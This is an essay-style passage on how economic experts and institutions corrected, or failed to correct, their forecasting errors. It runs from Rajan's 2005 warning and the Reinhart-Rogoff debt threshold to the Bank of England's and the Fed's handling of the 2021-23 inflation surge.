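In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the lessons of Alan Greenspan's years at the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005). He argued that fund managers gained a lot from high returns, lost little from poor ones and worried about how they compared with their rivals. They therefore had reason to take risks that seldom went wrong but did great damage when they did, and to take the same risks as everyone else.

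An invented example shows why such risks are attractive. A fund manager earns an extra 1% a year by selling insurance against a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost her fund 30%. On average, her clients lose about 0.5% a year from this. But there is a 77% chance of no disaster in five years, and until one happens, she looks better than a more careful rival.

Rajan said that recent changes might have created a greater, though still small, probability of a catastrophic meltdown, but he did not forecast a crisis in any particular year. He suggested changing managers' incentives so that they took less risk. Nobody can give his forecast a Brier score, because "still small" is not a number, and a single crisis would not show whether he had the probability right.

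Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the formal reply the same day. He argued that new ways of dividing and trading risk had made banks more robust, and he was sceptical of Rajan's remedies. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, said his view was "very much influenced by observing Alan Greenspan's approach" over eighteen years, and he called that approach the "Greenspan doctrine". This looks like deference, and it was a poor occasion for disagreeing with Greenspan, but Kohn also had evidence for his view, having watched the economy recover quickly from several financial shocks in those years.

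Rajan was eminent too, yet his own institution, the IMF, did little with his warning. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that his concerns had not shaped the IMF's main publications, even those his own department produced. As late as summer 2008, management was confident that "the US has avoided a hard landing".

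The evaluators blamed groupthink, analysis that paid too little attention to the financial system, and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. They also found self-censorship. Several senior staff thought that voicing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while staff who agreed with the consensus expected no penalty if it proved wrong. Staff economists were sometimes "in awe of" the reputation and expertise of officials in the rich countries they were assessing. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views on the United States were similar to the Federal Reserve's even when the housing market was clearly under strain.

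This is direct evidence for the critics' fourth premise, because people inside the institution said they had held back. The evidence is weakened by the fact that staff who missed the crisis had a motive to tell evaluators they had seen it and kept quiet. Some of the deference was sensible, since the Federal Reserve had more economists and far better data on American banks than the IMF did. But governments pay the IMF for a second opinion, and it cannot provide one by repeating what the Federal Reserve believes.

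The IMF accepted the main finding. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, its managing director, called the failure to warn a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*. In a formal response (IMF, 2011), the staff pointed to changes such as an early warning exercise, more research on how finance affects the economy, and compulsory checks on the most important financial centres. The admission came more than five years after Rajan's speech and more than two years after the crash.

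The Federal Reserve later publishes transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings, so researchers can look for deference in the discussion itself. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) studied the transcripts and found that members tended to interpret disturbing facts favourably. Economic Sociology's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that the committee showed little recognition of a serious financial crisis as late as December 2007.

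Fligstein and colleagues attribute this to macroeconomic theory, which members used to make sense of the news. Members could discuss falling house prices as a drag on consumer spending, and market turmoil as a separate problem. But they struggled to connect unpaid mortgages with the securities banks had made from them, and those securities with the survival of the banks. Public documents show a similar gap. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund so large that the New York Fed arranged its rescue in 1998, but only 12 of the 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from the next decade mention the fund, according to an article on VoxEU.

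Shared theory explains the timing better than Greenspan's personal authority does. He retired in January 2006, and his successor's committee was still slow to see the danger almost two years later. However, the doctrine he made respectable may have kept its influence after he left, and members may have had doubts that they chose not to voice in the recorded meetings. Greenspan also admitted error sooner than the critics' third premise implies. In October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, he told Congress that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work.

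### Was Rajan a better forecaster?

Rajan looks wise because the crisis happened, but so many people predict disasters that someone will have predicted each one that occurs. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters to show that a correct prediction of a rare event can even be a sign of poor judgment. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had won by going against the consensus did worst overall in three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts.

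In an invented example, 90 of 100 forecasters are careful and 10 are alarmists. In an ordinary year, 1% of the careful forecasters warn of a crisis, and in a year when one is coming, 5% do. Half of the alarmists warn every year, whatever the evidence. When a crisis comes, an average of 4.5 careful forecasters and 5 alarmists will have predicted it. The alarmists are a tenth of the profession but more than half of those who seem to have foreseen the crisis, although their warnings contain no information.

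On this reasoning, Rajan's success is weak evidence that he forecasts better than Kohn, and a government that followed whoever predicted the last crash might be following an alarmist. But the case against the IMF holds however good a forecaster Rajan is, because he had described a mechanism that its staff could have investigated. They could have asked how banks paid their traders, who held the riskiest securities, and what would happen if everyone tried to sell at once. Investigating would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a crisis was small. An institution whose staff fear that disagreeing will hurt their careers also has a problem, whether or not the dissenters are right.

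### The 90% debt threshold

After the crash, governments had to decide how quickly to reduce their deficits. In January 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who had been the IMF's chief economist before Rajan, published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They sorted 20 advanced economies by public debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of a country's yearly output. They reported that growth since the Second World War had averaged −0.1% a year when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and about 3% or more at lower levels of debt.

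Politicians treated 90% as a threshold above which growth would drop sharply. LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity* lists the US congressman Paul Ryan, George Osborne, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, among those who cited the paper. Ryan's 2013 budget plan described it as "conclusive empirical evidence" that so much debt harmed growth, a much stronger claim than a table of averages could support. Economists had objected from the start that slow growth might cause high debt rather than the reverse, since tax revenue falls in a slump. That objection was sound, but it did not challenge the −0.1% figure itself.

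Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the figure and could not. Early in 2013 he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it to him at the start of April. On 15 April he and two of his professors published their critique. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, put average growth above the 90% threshold at 2.2%, and identified three main reasons for the difference:

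- *Weighting.* Reinhart and Rogoff averaged the high-debt years within each country and then averaged the countries, so one year in New Zealand counted as much as nineteen in Britain.
- *Missing data.* They left out several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand in which debt was high.
- *A spreadsheet error.* A formula stopped five rows too soon and omitted Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

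The country averages in the critique make it possible to apply the problems one after another:

| Calculation for debt above 90% of GDP | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All available data, each year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Each country counted equally instead | 1.9% |
| Early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand also left out | 0.3% |
| Belgium also left out, because of the spreadsheet error | 0.0% |
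| One figure for New Zealand also copied wrongly | −0.1% |

In this sequence the Excel error accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.3 points, although the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributes the −0.1% to it, and most people remember the story that way. Any of the three problems alone would have lowered the average only from 2.2% to 1.9%. The larger drop came from combining the weighting with the missing data. New Zealand had five high-debt years, in which growth averaged 2.6%. With four of them left out, only 1951 remained, when output fell by 7.6%, and that year made up a seventh of the final average.

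Reinhart and Rogoff replied within days, admitting the spreadsheet error, and later issued a formal correction. They denied choosing data to suit their argument and said their data set still had gaps when they wrote the paper. They also defended counting each country equally, arguing that a few countries with long periods of high debt would otherwise dominate the result. That concern is generally fair, since nineteen years in one country are not nineteen independent observations, but it does not justify giving so much weight to one year in New Zealand.

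Their best reply was that the original paper also reported medians, which are less sensitive to one extreme figure, and that median growth was only about one percentage point lower above the threshold. The corrected averages show a similar gap, with growth of 3.2% when debt is between 60% and 90% and 2.2% when it is higher. An economy that loses a point of growth every year for two decades ends up about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The corrected figures therefore no longer show a sharp drop in growth above the threshold, but they still show an association between high debt and slower growth. Neither side's averages can show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. The dispute continued into the next year, when Pollin (2014) was still defending the critique in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

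The correction took three years and three months, but Herndon and his professors published it within about two weeks of his getting the spreadsheet. The original paper had appeared in an issue of conference papers that the journal does not referee in the usual way, and readers could not check the calculation from the published tables. Publishing the spreadsheet in 2010 would probably have sped up the correction more than any change in attitudes to authority.

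The economists' authority delayed the correction somewhat. Robert Pollin, one of Herndon's professors, told reporters that he at first assumed his student was wrong because "these are eminent economists and he's a graduate student". He pressed Herndon for about a month before he was convinced. Pollin's doubt was reasonable, and the extra checking probably improved the critique. Other people may have failed to reproduce the figure earlier and blamed themselves, but no one knows how many. On the other hand, the paper's fame made a student more likely to test it, and the same mistakes in an obscure paper might still be uncorrected.

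The error's effect on policy is harder to determine. Ryan and Osborne already wanted smaller deficits and kept that position when the figure proved wrong. They may have used the paper to support a decision they would have made anyway.

### The IMF corrects itself

The IMF made a different mistake about budget cuts, which its own chief economist exposed. It misjudged the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output falls for each dollar of spending cuts or tax rises. If the multiplier is 0.5, cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.5%.

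Forecasters rarely state the multiplier they are using. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, inferred the error from the pattern of forecasts that failed. Olivier Blanchard was then the IMF's chief economist and Daniel Leigh worked in his department. They took forecasts from early 2010 for 26 European economies and estimated this equation:

growth forecast error = α + β × planned budget cuts + everything else

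The forecast error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth, and the planned cuts are measured as a share of GDP. If forecasters had allowed correctly for the cuts, the error would not vary with their size, and β would be zero. Blanchard and Leigh estimated β at about −1.1. For each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts, output was about 1.1% lower than forecast.

Suppose that one country plans cuts worth 1% of GDP and another plans cuts worth 4%, and that the forecaster uses a multiplier of 0.5. She expects the cuts to reduce output by 0.5% and 2%. If the true multiplier is 1.6, output falls by 1.6% and 6.4%, so her forecasts are too high by 1.1 and 4.4 points. The error grows by 1.1 points for every point of cuts, which is what Blanchard and Leigh found. The slope therefore measures the gap between the true multiplier and the assumed one:

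true multiplier = assumed multiplier − β = 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6

The 0.5 is itself an estimate of the multiplier forecasters had assumed. In October 2012, when the IMF first published the finding in its *World Economic Outlook*, it put the true multiplier between 0.9 and 1.7. Even at 0.9, cuts reduced output in the short run by nearly twice as much as forecasters had thought.

The result may be flawed because the countries that planned the largest cuts were also in the deepest trouble. Something else, such as failing banks, could have both reduced growth and limited the government's options. Blanchard and Leigh adjusted for banking crises, debt levels and other factors, and the relationship remained. But with only 26 countries, one extreme case can change the result substantially. An article on VoxEU cites OECD research suggesting that the result depends on including Greece. CPB, the Dutch government's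 economic forecasting bureau, updated the estimates and found less convincing evidence of large multipliers in 2012 and 2013 than in 2009. Blanchard and Leigh had also found a weaker relationship in later years, and suggested that forecasters had partly learned from their mistake and that multipliers had partly come down.

Nobody had forced the IMF to publish this finding. The forecasts were about two and a half years old when it appeared, and the figures for 2011 had been available for less than a year, so the correction could hardly have come much sooner. Blanchard damaged his own department's forecasting record by publishing it, contrary to the critics' third premise. His seniority probably helped, since a junior economist with the same equation would have had more to fear and might have got less attention. The 2013 paper carried a standard notice that it did not represent the views of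 the IMF, though, so the IMF could publish the finding without formally admitting the error.

According to the VoxEU article, the finding clearly influenced the policy debate and possibly policy in some countries. It came too late for countries that had already made deep cuts. It also did not show that those countries should have avoided cuts altogether, because a government that cannot borrow may have to make them regardless of the multiplier's size.

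### What chosen cases can show

Rajan and Blanchard held the same post at the IMF, yet it neglected Rajan's warning and published Blanchard's. The IMF may have become more open to dissent after the crisis, but the two men also had different evidence. Blanchard could point to forecasts that had already failed, while Rajan was warning of something that had not happened. Past growth figures are harder to dispute than a warning, which an adviser can contest for years. This would also explain why Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error at once but continued to argue about the weighting, which is a matter of judgment.

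Samuelson's forecasts do not fit this explanation, because the evidence against them accumulated for years without changing the book's basic picture. He could blame the weather for each disappointing year, and no single year's figures could refute a forecast for the next century.

These episodes show that eminent experts sometimes correct themselves and that authority sometimes silences people, but they cannot show how often either happens. Historians write about errors that were large, embarrassing and slow to come to light, so famous cases make correction look slower than it usually is. When an official spots and fixes a colleague's mistake before a meeting, nobody writes about it. Famous cases also leave out the mistakes of obscure advisers, which may last longer because nobody checks them.

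A single case also cannot show what would have happened if the expert had been unknown. The closest comparison is McConnell, who made the same mistake as Samuelson but was less famous. A better test would collect a large set of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, record who objected and why, and then measure how long famous and little-known forecasters took to revise their views. Finance ministries and central banks could do this with their own internal papers.

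## The inflation of 2021 to 2023 and the reviews that followed

Central banks publish inflation forecasts every quarter, so researchers can study all of them rather than only the famous mistakes. Private forecasters predict the same figures without any official authority. Both groups were badly wrong when prices surged in 2021, and researchers can use the dated forecasts to investigate how much of the error came from bad luck and how much from slow correction.

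In its April 2021 policy statement, the Federal Reserve attributed the rise in US inflation largely to "transitory" factors, such as shortages while the economy reopened after the pandemic. The Bank of England took a similar view. The table shows the peak in UK inflation that the Bank forecast in its quarterly Monetary Policy Reports, and Fed officials' median forecast for US inflation over the year to the end of 2022.

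| Forecasts made in (Bank / Fed) | Bank: peak of UK inflation | Fed: US inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| May / June 2021 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| August / September 2021 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| November / December 2021 | about 5% | 2.6% |
| February / March 2022 | about 7.25% | 4.3% |
| May / June 2022 | just over 10% | 5.2% |
| August / September 2022 | just over 13% | 5.4% |
| November / December 2022 | about 11% | 5.6% |
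| Outcome | 11.1% | just under 6% |

Fed officials raised their forecast six times in a row and still ended slightly too low. The Bank raised its forecast five times in a row and then overshot. A forecaster who uses everything she knows should be as likely to revise down as up, so six increases in a row should happen by chance only about once in 64 times. But some of the later increases had a new cause, the soaring energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The repeated increases therefore give reason to suspect slow correction but do not prove it.

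Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, told Congress at the end of November 2021 that it was time to retire the word "transitory". The Bank of England first raised interest rates that December, and the Fed followed in March 2022. The Irish Times' *What we must still learn about the great inflation disaster* (2024) calculates that UK prices rose 21.6% in the three years to March 2024, about as much as they should have risen in ten.

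### The dissenters

The best-known dissenter was Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In The Washington Post in February 2021, he estimated that the government's planned $1.9 trillion stimulus was at least three times as large as the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. He warned that the stimulus might cause inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. Olivier Blanchard, who had exposed the IMF's error about budget cuts, gave a similar warning.

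Summers was less certain than people remember. In March 2021 he gave a one-in-three chance each to accelerating inflation, a sharp slowdown after the Fed stepped in, and healthy growth without inflation. Inflation did accelerate, so his forecast of it has a Brier score of (1/3 − 1)² = 0.44. That is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but much better than the 0.90 for a 5% forecast.

He did not win the argument, despite his standing. Congress passed the stimulus, and Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary and a former chair of the Fed, called the risk of inflation small and manageable. Deference to eminent people cannot settle a dispute when they disagree. In May 2022, Yellen told CNN that she had been wrong about the path of inflation, an unusually plain admission from a serving official.

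Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, voted in May and June 2021 to cut back its bond purchases, and lost by eight votes to one both times. In his last speech before leaving, he said he expected inflation to be nearer 4% than 3% by the end of the year, but it was 5.4%. The investment blog Money Moves Markets (2021) had forecast a year ahead that inflation would be 3.2% in late 2021, based partly on a surge in the money supply. That was also too low, but closer than the Bank's forecasts at the time.

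Other critics thought the Bank had become too gloomy about inflation. In October 2021, Tax Research UK's *The Bank of England is moving towards inflation pessimism* (2021) made this argument and quoted IMF economists who expected inflation to return to pre-pandemic levels by mid-2022. An official reading the critics at the time would have found confident people on both sides and could not have known which to follow.

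### Forecasts of unemployment and recession

Summers's next forecast shows the danger of following whoever was right last time. In June 2022, when US inflation was 9.1%, he said in London that containing it would take five years of unemployment at 6%, two years at 7.5% or one year at 10%. If inflation holds steady at 5% unemployment, each option amounts to five "point-years" of extra unemployment, which is the number of percentage points above 5% multiplied by the number of years.

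Inflation fell to 3.0% within a year without any of them, and unemployment stayed below 4% for nearly all of the next eighteen months. Summers's defenders can point out that inflation never settled at the Fed's 2% target, and The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026) reports that it was still well above target in June 2026. But inflation still fell by about six points without the unemployment he had said was necessary. His 2021 warning was based on the size of the stimulus, while his 2022 forecast depended on how much unemployment it takes to bring inflation down, so being right about the first was weak evidence that he would be right about the second.

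Many economists were also too sure that a recession was coming. In October 2022, economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63% on average, and a Bloomberg Economics model put it at 100%. Output instead grew by about 3% during 2023. The 63% forecast has a Brier score of 0.40, and the 100% forecast scores 1, the worst possible. A single event cannot show whether the surveyed economists were badly calibrated, but it does show that the model's forecast of a certain recession was wrong.

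The Bank made a similar mistake. In November 2022 it forecast a recession lasting until the middle of 2024, but the British economy shrank only slightly, in late 2023. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, attributes the error partly to the Bank's practice of assuming that interest rates and energy prices will follow the path that financial markets expect. Markets correctly expected interest rates to peak at about 5.25%, so that assumption does little to explain the error. The energy assumption explains more, because gas prices fell faster than markets had expected. Bank staff have since concluded that their own analysis was also wrong, because it overestimated how much expensive energy would harm output.

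### How much was bad luck?

In July 2023, the Bank of England's governing body asked Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting. He recommended, among other things, that staff identify and explain large errors, and the first result was the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026. It starts with the August 2021 forecast, which had inflation peaking at 4.0% at the end of that year and returning towards 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 and averaged 10.8% over the last quarter of that year, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast.

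Bank staff estimated what the forecast would have been if they had known about later events:

- Energy prices explain about 4 of the 8.2 points. In the third quarter of 2022, gas cost more than four times as much as markets had expected a year earlier.
- Unexpected rises in the prices of other countries' exports explain nearly 1 point, using the Bank's usual assumptions about how such costs reach British shops.
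- Another 2 points or so came from firms passing on those costs faster and more fully than the Bank usually assumes.

The first two items are mostly bad luck, since hardly anybody foresaw the war or its effect on gas. The third is a mistake about how the economy works, though perhaps an understandable one, because nearly every firm faced the same shock at once. Interest rates were also higher than the forecast had assumed, which pushed inflation down.

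Staff calculated the energy estimate with a model they had improved after the crisis, partly to handle energy better. So a forecaster in 2021 who knew the future price of gas, but had only that year's models, might not have predicted all 4 points. Still, critics of the Bank reach a similar conclusion about the peak. *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025) cites an estimate that energy and import prices caused about three-quarters of it, on a slightly different measure of inflation.

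Luck explains much less of the errors that followed. The two-year-ahead forecasts that the Bank made from August 2021 onwards were too low, on average by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices cannot be the reason, because they turned out lower than several of those forecasts had assumed. The most likely cause is that workers sought higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raised prices to cover the pay. Staff knew about this mechanism and adjusted the forecasts using their own judgment to allow for it, which reduced the errors but did not remove them.

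### Accuracy, bias and efficiency

Bank staff also tested forecasts from 2015 to 2025 in three ways. To measure accuracy, they squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives extra weight to big misses. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have a simple average of 2 but score about 2.4 on this measure.

A test for bias keeps the plus and minus signs of the errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A forecaster who is 2 points too high one year and 2 points too low the next is unbiased, though less accurate than a biased forecaster who is always half a point too low. The efficiency tests check whether the forecaster failed to use information she had. For example, if outcomes usually exceed her forecasts after she raises them, she should have raised them further.

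These are the results for forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. A positive average error means the outcome was higher than the forecast.

| | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 | Average error, 2015–19 | Average error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Output growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
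| Unemployment | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts had almost no bias before the pandemic and a large one afterwards. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, an earlier paper by Bank economists Kanngiesser and Willems, found them unbiased, so the finding of bias depends on the period studied. A few large shocks in one direction can also make good forecasts look biased. A simple statistical model that predicted inflation only from its own past underpredicted it by an average of 3.3 percentage points in 2022–25, which was more than the Bank did.

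The Bank's errors on unemployment were smaller but more worrying. It overpredicted unemployment on average in both periods, and its forecasts failed most of the efficiency tests. Its own evaluation office had pointed out the same bias in 2015. The errors changed direction only in late 2024, when the labour market weakened and unemployment began to exceed the forecasts. Some of the error came from the pandemic, when the Bank assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on its announced date, but the government kept extending it. However, the Bank had also been overpredicting unemployment before the pandemic.

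Staff also ran the test that Blanchard and Leigh had used on the IMF's forecasts. The results suggested that the Bank had underestimated the effect of higher wages on inflation two or three years later, and also how quickly and strongly higher interest rates reduce inflation. The two mistakes push forecasts in opposite directions, and the results are sensitive to which years are included.

The best defence of the Bank is that none of the alternatives staff tested consistently beat its forecasts over the decade. The alternatives were three statistical or economic models and the average of outside forecasters. One year ahead, the outside forecasters' typical error on inflation was about 10% larger than the Bank's, and two years ahead there was no difference. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to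 common benchmarks.

Unemployment is the one clear exception. The simple statistical model beat the Bank's forecasts up to a year ahead, and its typical error for the current quarter was about a third as large as the Bank's. The furlough assumption explains part of this gap too. Matching other forecasters also does not show that the Bank corrected its errors as quickly as it could have, because the others may have been equally slow.

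### Should a run of errors have set off an alarm?

In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), the Oxford econometricians Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue that the Bank could have reacted sooner. They accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the errors but say that "tardy reactions also mattered". They recommend watching for large errors in the same direction in one-month-ahead forecasts.

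Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, explain why two such errors are informative. In April 2021, UK prices came in about 0.7% above the path projected by their simple model, whose typical error had been 0.2%. One miss of that size could mean several things, and the size of the gap in the following months helps to tell them apart:

| What has happened | Gap in month 1 | Gap in month 2 | Gap in month 3 |
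|---|---|---|---|
| A blip or measurement error | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| A one-off jump in prices | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Faster inflation that gradually slows | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Faster inflation that continues | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

If the gap in the second month is well above 0.7%, the forecaster can rule out a blip and a one-off jump. She should then add the new trend to her model instead of waiting for inflation to return to normal. In simulations, the method nearly always took only one or two months to detect a change in trend that was large compared with the usual noise. Adding a trend when nothing had changed made forecasts slightly worse.

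The method detected changes in the trend of British prices in spring 2021, autumn 2021 and spring 2022. For 16 months after the third change was detected, the model's price forecasts had a typical error of less than half a percent, and they captured both the peak in annual inflation and most of the fall. Part of the fall was arithmetic, as the authors acknowledge, because annual inflation drops when a month of large price rises is no longer in the latest twelve, even if prices keep rising.

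This is good evidence that the Bank should monitor such errors, but it does not show that doing so would have prevented the surge. Castle and colleagues produced their forecasts afterwards, when they knew that the changes in trend were real. Their year-ahead forecasts after the first two changes were also poor, because each time another change soon followed. Policymakers needed year-ahead forecasts in 2021, because interest rates take a year or more to have most of their effect. By the time the method worked well at long range, in spring 2022, the Bank was already forecasting that inflation would peak at just over 10%.

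The method would probably have helped most by leading the committee to drop its assumption that inflation would soon fade. A committee has to wait two years to check a two-year forecast, and even then the errors overlap, since one shock can throw off eight quarterly forecasts in a row. Monthly errors arrive sooner and overlap much less. A committee can use them to tell that an old trend has ended, though not how long the new one will last.

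Bernanke also thought the Bank adapted too slowly, but he gave a different explanation. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, and used judgment to cover up problems in the models. The most serious weakness he found was the equipment. Some software was out of date, staff had to move results between models by hand, and producing the next forecast left them little time to study why the last one had failed. Under these conditions, even an adviser who is neither arrogant nor afraid to admit a mistake may repeat it because she has no time to look for the cause.

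Hendry and a colleague, John Muellbauer, are less forgiving. In Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, they write that the Bank's own research had shown by 2015 that its main model performed badly, yet the Bank was still using it when inflation began to rise sharply. They also accuse the Bank of ignoring the parts of earlier reviews that it disliked.

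### The charge of groupthink

*Making an independent Bank of England work better*, published by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee in November 2023, concluded that a lack of intellectual diversity at the Bank was one reason its forecasts were not challenged enough. The same committee had warned in July 2021 that inflation would be harder to control if the Bank responded too late. Cebr (2023), a London consultancy, objected to blaming the Bank's failures on its models alone, since people choose the models and decide how to use them.

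However, forecasters who had no part in the Bank's discussions made errors of about the same size. In Bernanke's comparison of year-ahead inflation forecasts for spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the Bank's typical error was 4.60 points and that of the average outside forecast was 4.67. The European and Swedish central banks had slightly larger errors, of about 5 points, and those of Canada, Norway and New Zealand had smaller ones, of between 3.1 and 4.2. Philip Shaw, an economist at the bank Investec, said he had "absolutely no relative criticism at all" of the Bank's forecasting, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms*.

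Deference within the Bank of England cannot be the main reason for its error, since outside forecasters erred as much as insiders did. Economists at private banks had no governor to fear, and their clients would have rewarded them for predicting the surge in inflation. The Bank's committee was not especially deferential either. Its members often vote against the majority in public, and in February 2022 four of the nine wanted a larger rise in interest rates than the one the committee chose. The Fed's committee looks more deferential, as it recorded no dissenting votes in 2021.

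The comparison does not show that the profession as a whole was blameless. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank's errors and those of outside forecasters, but any two forecasters who kept predicting about 2% while inflation rose to 11% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The correlation could therefore reflect a shared shock, shared theory or imitation. Forecasters trained on the same three decades of low inflation could all have believed that inflation would soon return to target, and Milo's work on the Fed suggests that private economists also take some of their views from central banks.

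The committee's charge is therefore plausible for economists in general but weak for the Bank alone. This affects the remedy. Encouraging junior staff to speak up will help if they disagree but keep quiet. If nearly everyone sincerely agrees, the Bank would have to hire people with different training or give weight to methods such as the Oxford one, which does not depend on a theory of inflation.

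### What the Bank changed

The Bank accepted Bernanke's recommendations, and the 2026 evaluation is one result. Staff plan to repeat it and have published the data and code so that outsiders can check their results. The Bank also took advice from a critic, Jennifer Castle. *Learning from forecast errors*, the technical paper behind the evaluation, thanks her for guidance on the methods.

The Bank has also changed the status of its main forecast. It used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". Now staff propose a forecast, and a majority of the committee only has to agree that it is a "reasonable baseline". Stock analysts cling to mistaken forecasts they have made in public, so committee members should find it easier to abandon a forecast they have not presented as their own. But they will also find it easier to disown a bad one, and perhaps nobody will feel responsible for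 explaining it.

Alongside the baseline, the Bank now makes more use of scenarios, which show what would happen if, for example, inflation proved more persistent. Bernanke favoured them because they show the risks and let the committee compare policies. Hendry and Muellbauer reply that a scenario from a bad model is "worse than useless". Scenarios are also hard to score unless the Bank says how likely each one is. If it publishes three and one comes close, it can claim to have considered that outcome even if it did not expect it.

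One episode from the crisis hints that scenarios can help. In August 2022 the Bank's main forecast assumed that energy prices would stay very high, but the committee also examined a scenario in which they fell as markets expected. By November the Bank had adopted the lower path in its main forecast. But it also had another reason to switch, because the government had just used market prices to set a cap on household energy bills.

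### The Fed says less

The Fed has moved in a different direction. For years it used forward guidance, meaning public statements about where interest rates were likely to go. It also publishes a "dot plot", in which officials anonymously mark the rate they expect at the end of each year. At his first meeting as chair in June 2026, Kevin Warsh did not submit a dot, and he launched a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). The committee unanimously agreed on a much shorter policy statement (The Business Times, 2026, *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review*), but it still published the other officials' projections.

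Warsh argued before he became chair that policymakers who reveal their forecasts can become trapped by them. The events of 2021 partly support him. In September 2020 the Fed had said it would keep interest rates near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. Officials had also said they would wind down their bond purchases before raising rates. These promises made it awkward to change course quickly, and the Fed was still buying bonds in early 2022, when inflation was above 7%.

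The Fed's dot plot, which charts officials' interest rate projections, was not much use as a forecast either. In June 2021 the median official expected rates to be close to zero at the end of 2022, but they were above 4%. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, concludes that Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth.

The most obvious drawback is uncertainty for everyone else. Daly (2026), in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, expects companies to face more volatile financial markets, which makes it harder to plan borrowing. Errors also become harder to correct, because officials who stop publishing forecasts will still make them, and be wrong at times, but outsiders will have no prompt record to score. The Fed releases its staff's forecasts only after five years. Without the quarterly projections,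 nobody outside the Fed could have compiled the American column of the first table in this section until 2027 at the earliest.

The Fed could avoid much of this problem by dropping its promises about interest rates while continuing to publish forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Warsh has recommended more openness before. In 2014 he reviewed the Bank of England's transparency, and the Bank followed his advice to publish the minutes of its meetings on the day of each decision instead of weeks later.

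### Has correction improved?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these changes makes central banks correct their errors faster. The Bank's evaluation covers forecasts made up to August 2025, before the main forecast had held its new status long enough to matter. A three-year forecast made at the end of 2025 cannot be scored until the end of 2028. The Fed's change is only months old. There is better evidence for Friedman's brief training for security officials than for any of these reforms, but that evidence covers only quick answers to a questionnaire.

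The Bank has already corrected some specific faults. It has improved how its main model handles energy, adjusted its assumptions about how quickly interest rates affect the economy, and begun to review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. These changes may not lead to better forecasts, because the Bank kept overpredicting unemployment for most of the decade after its 2015 evaluation.
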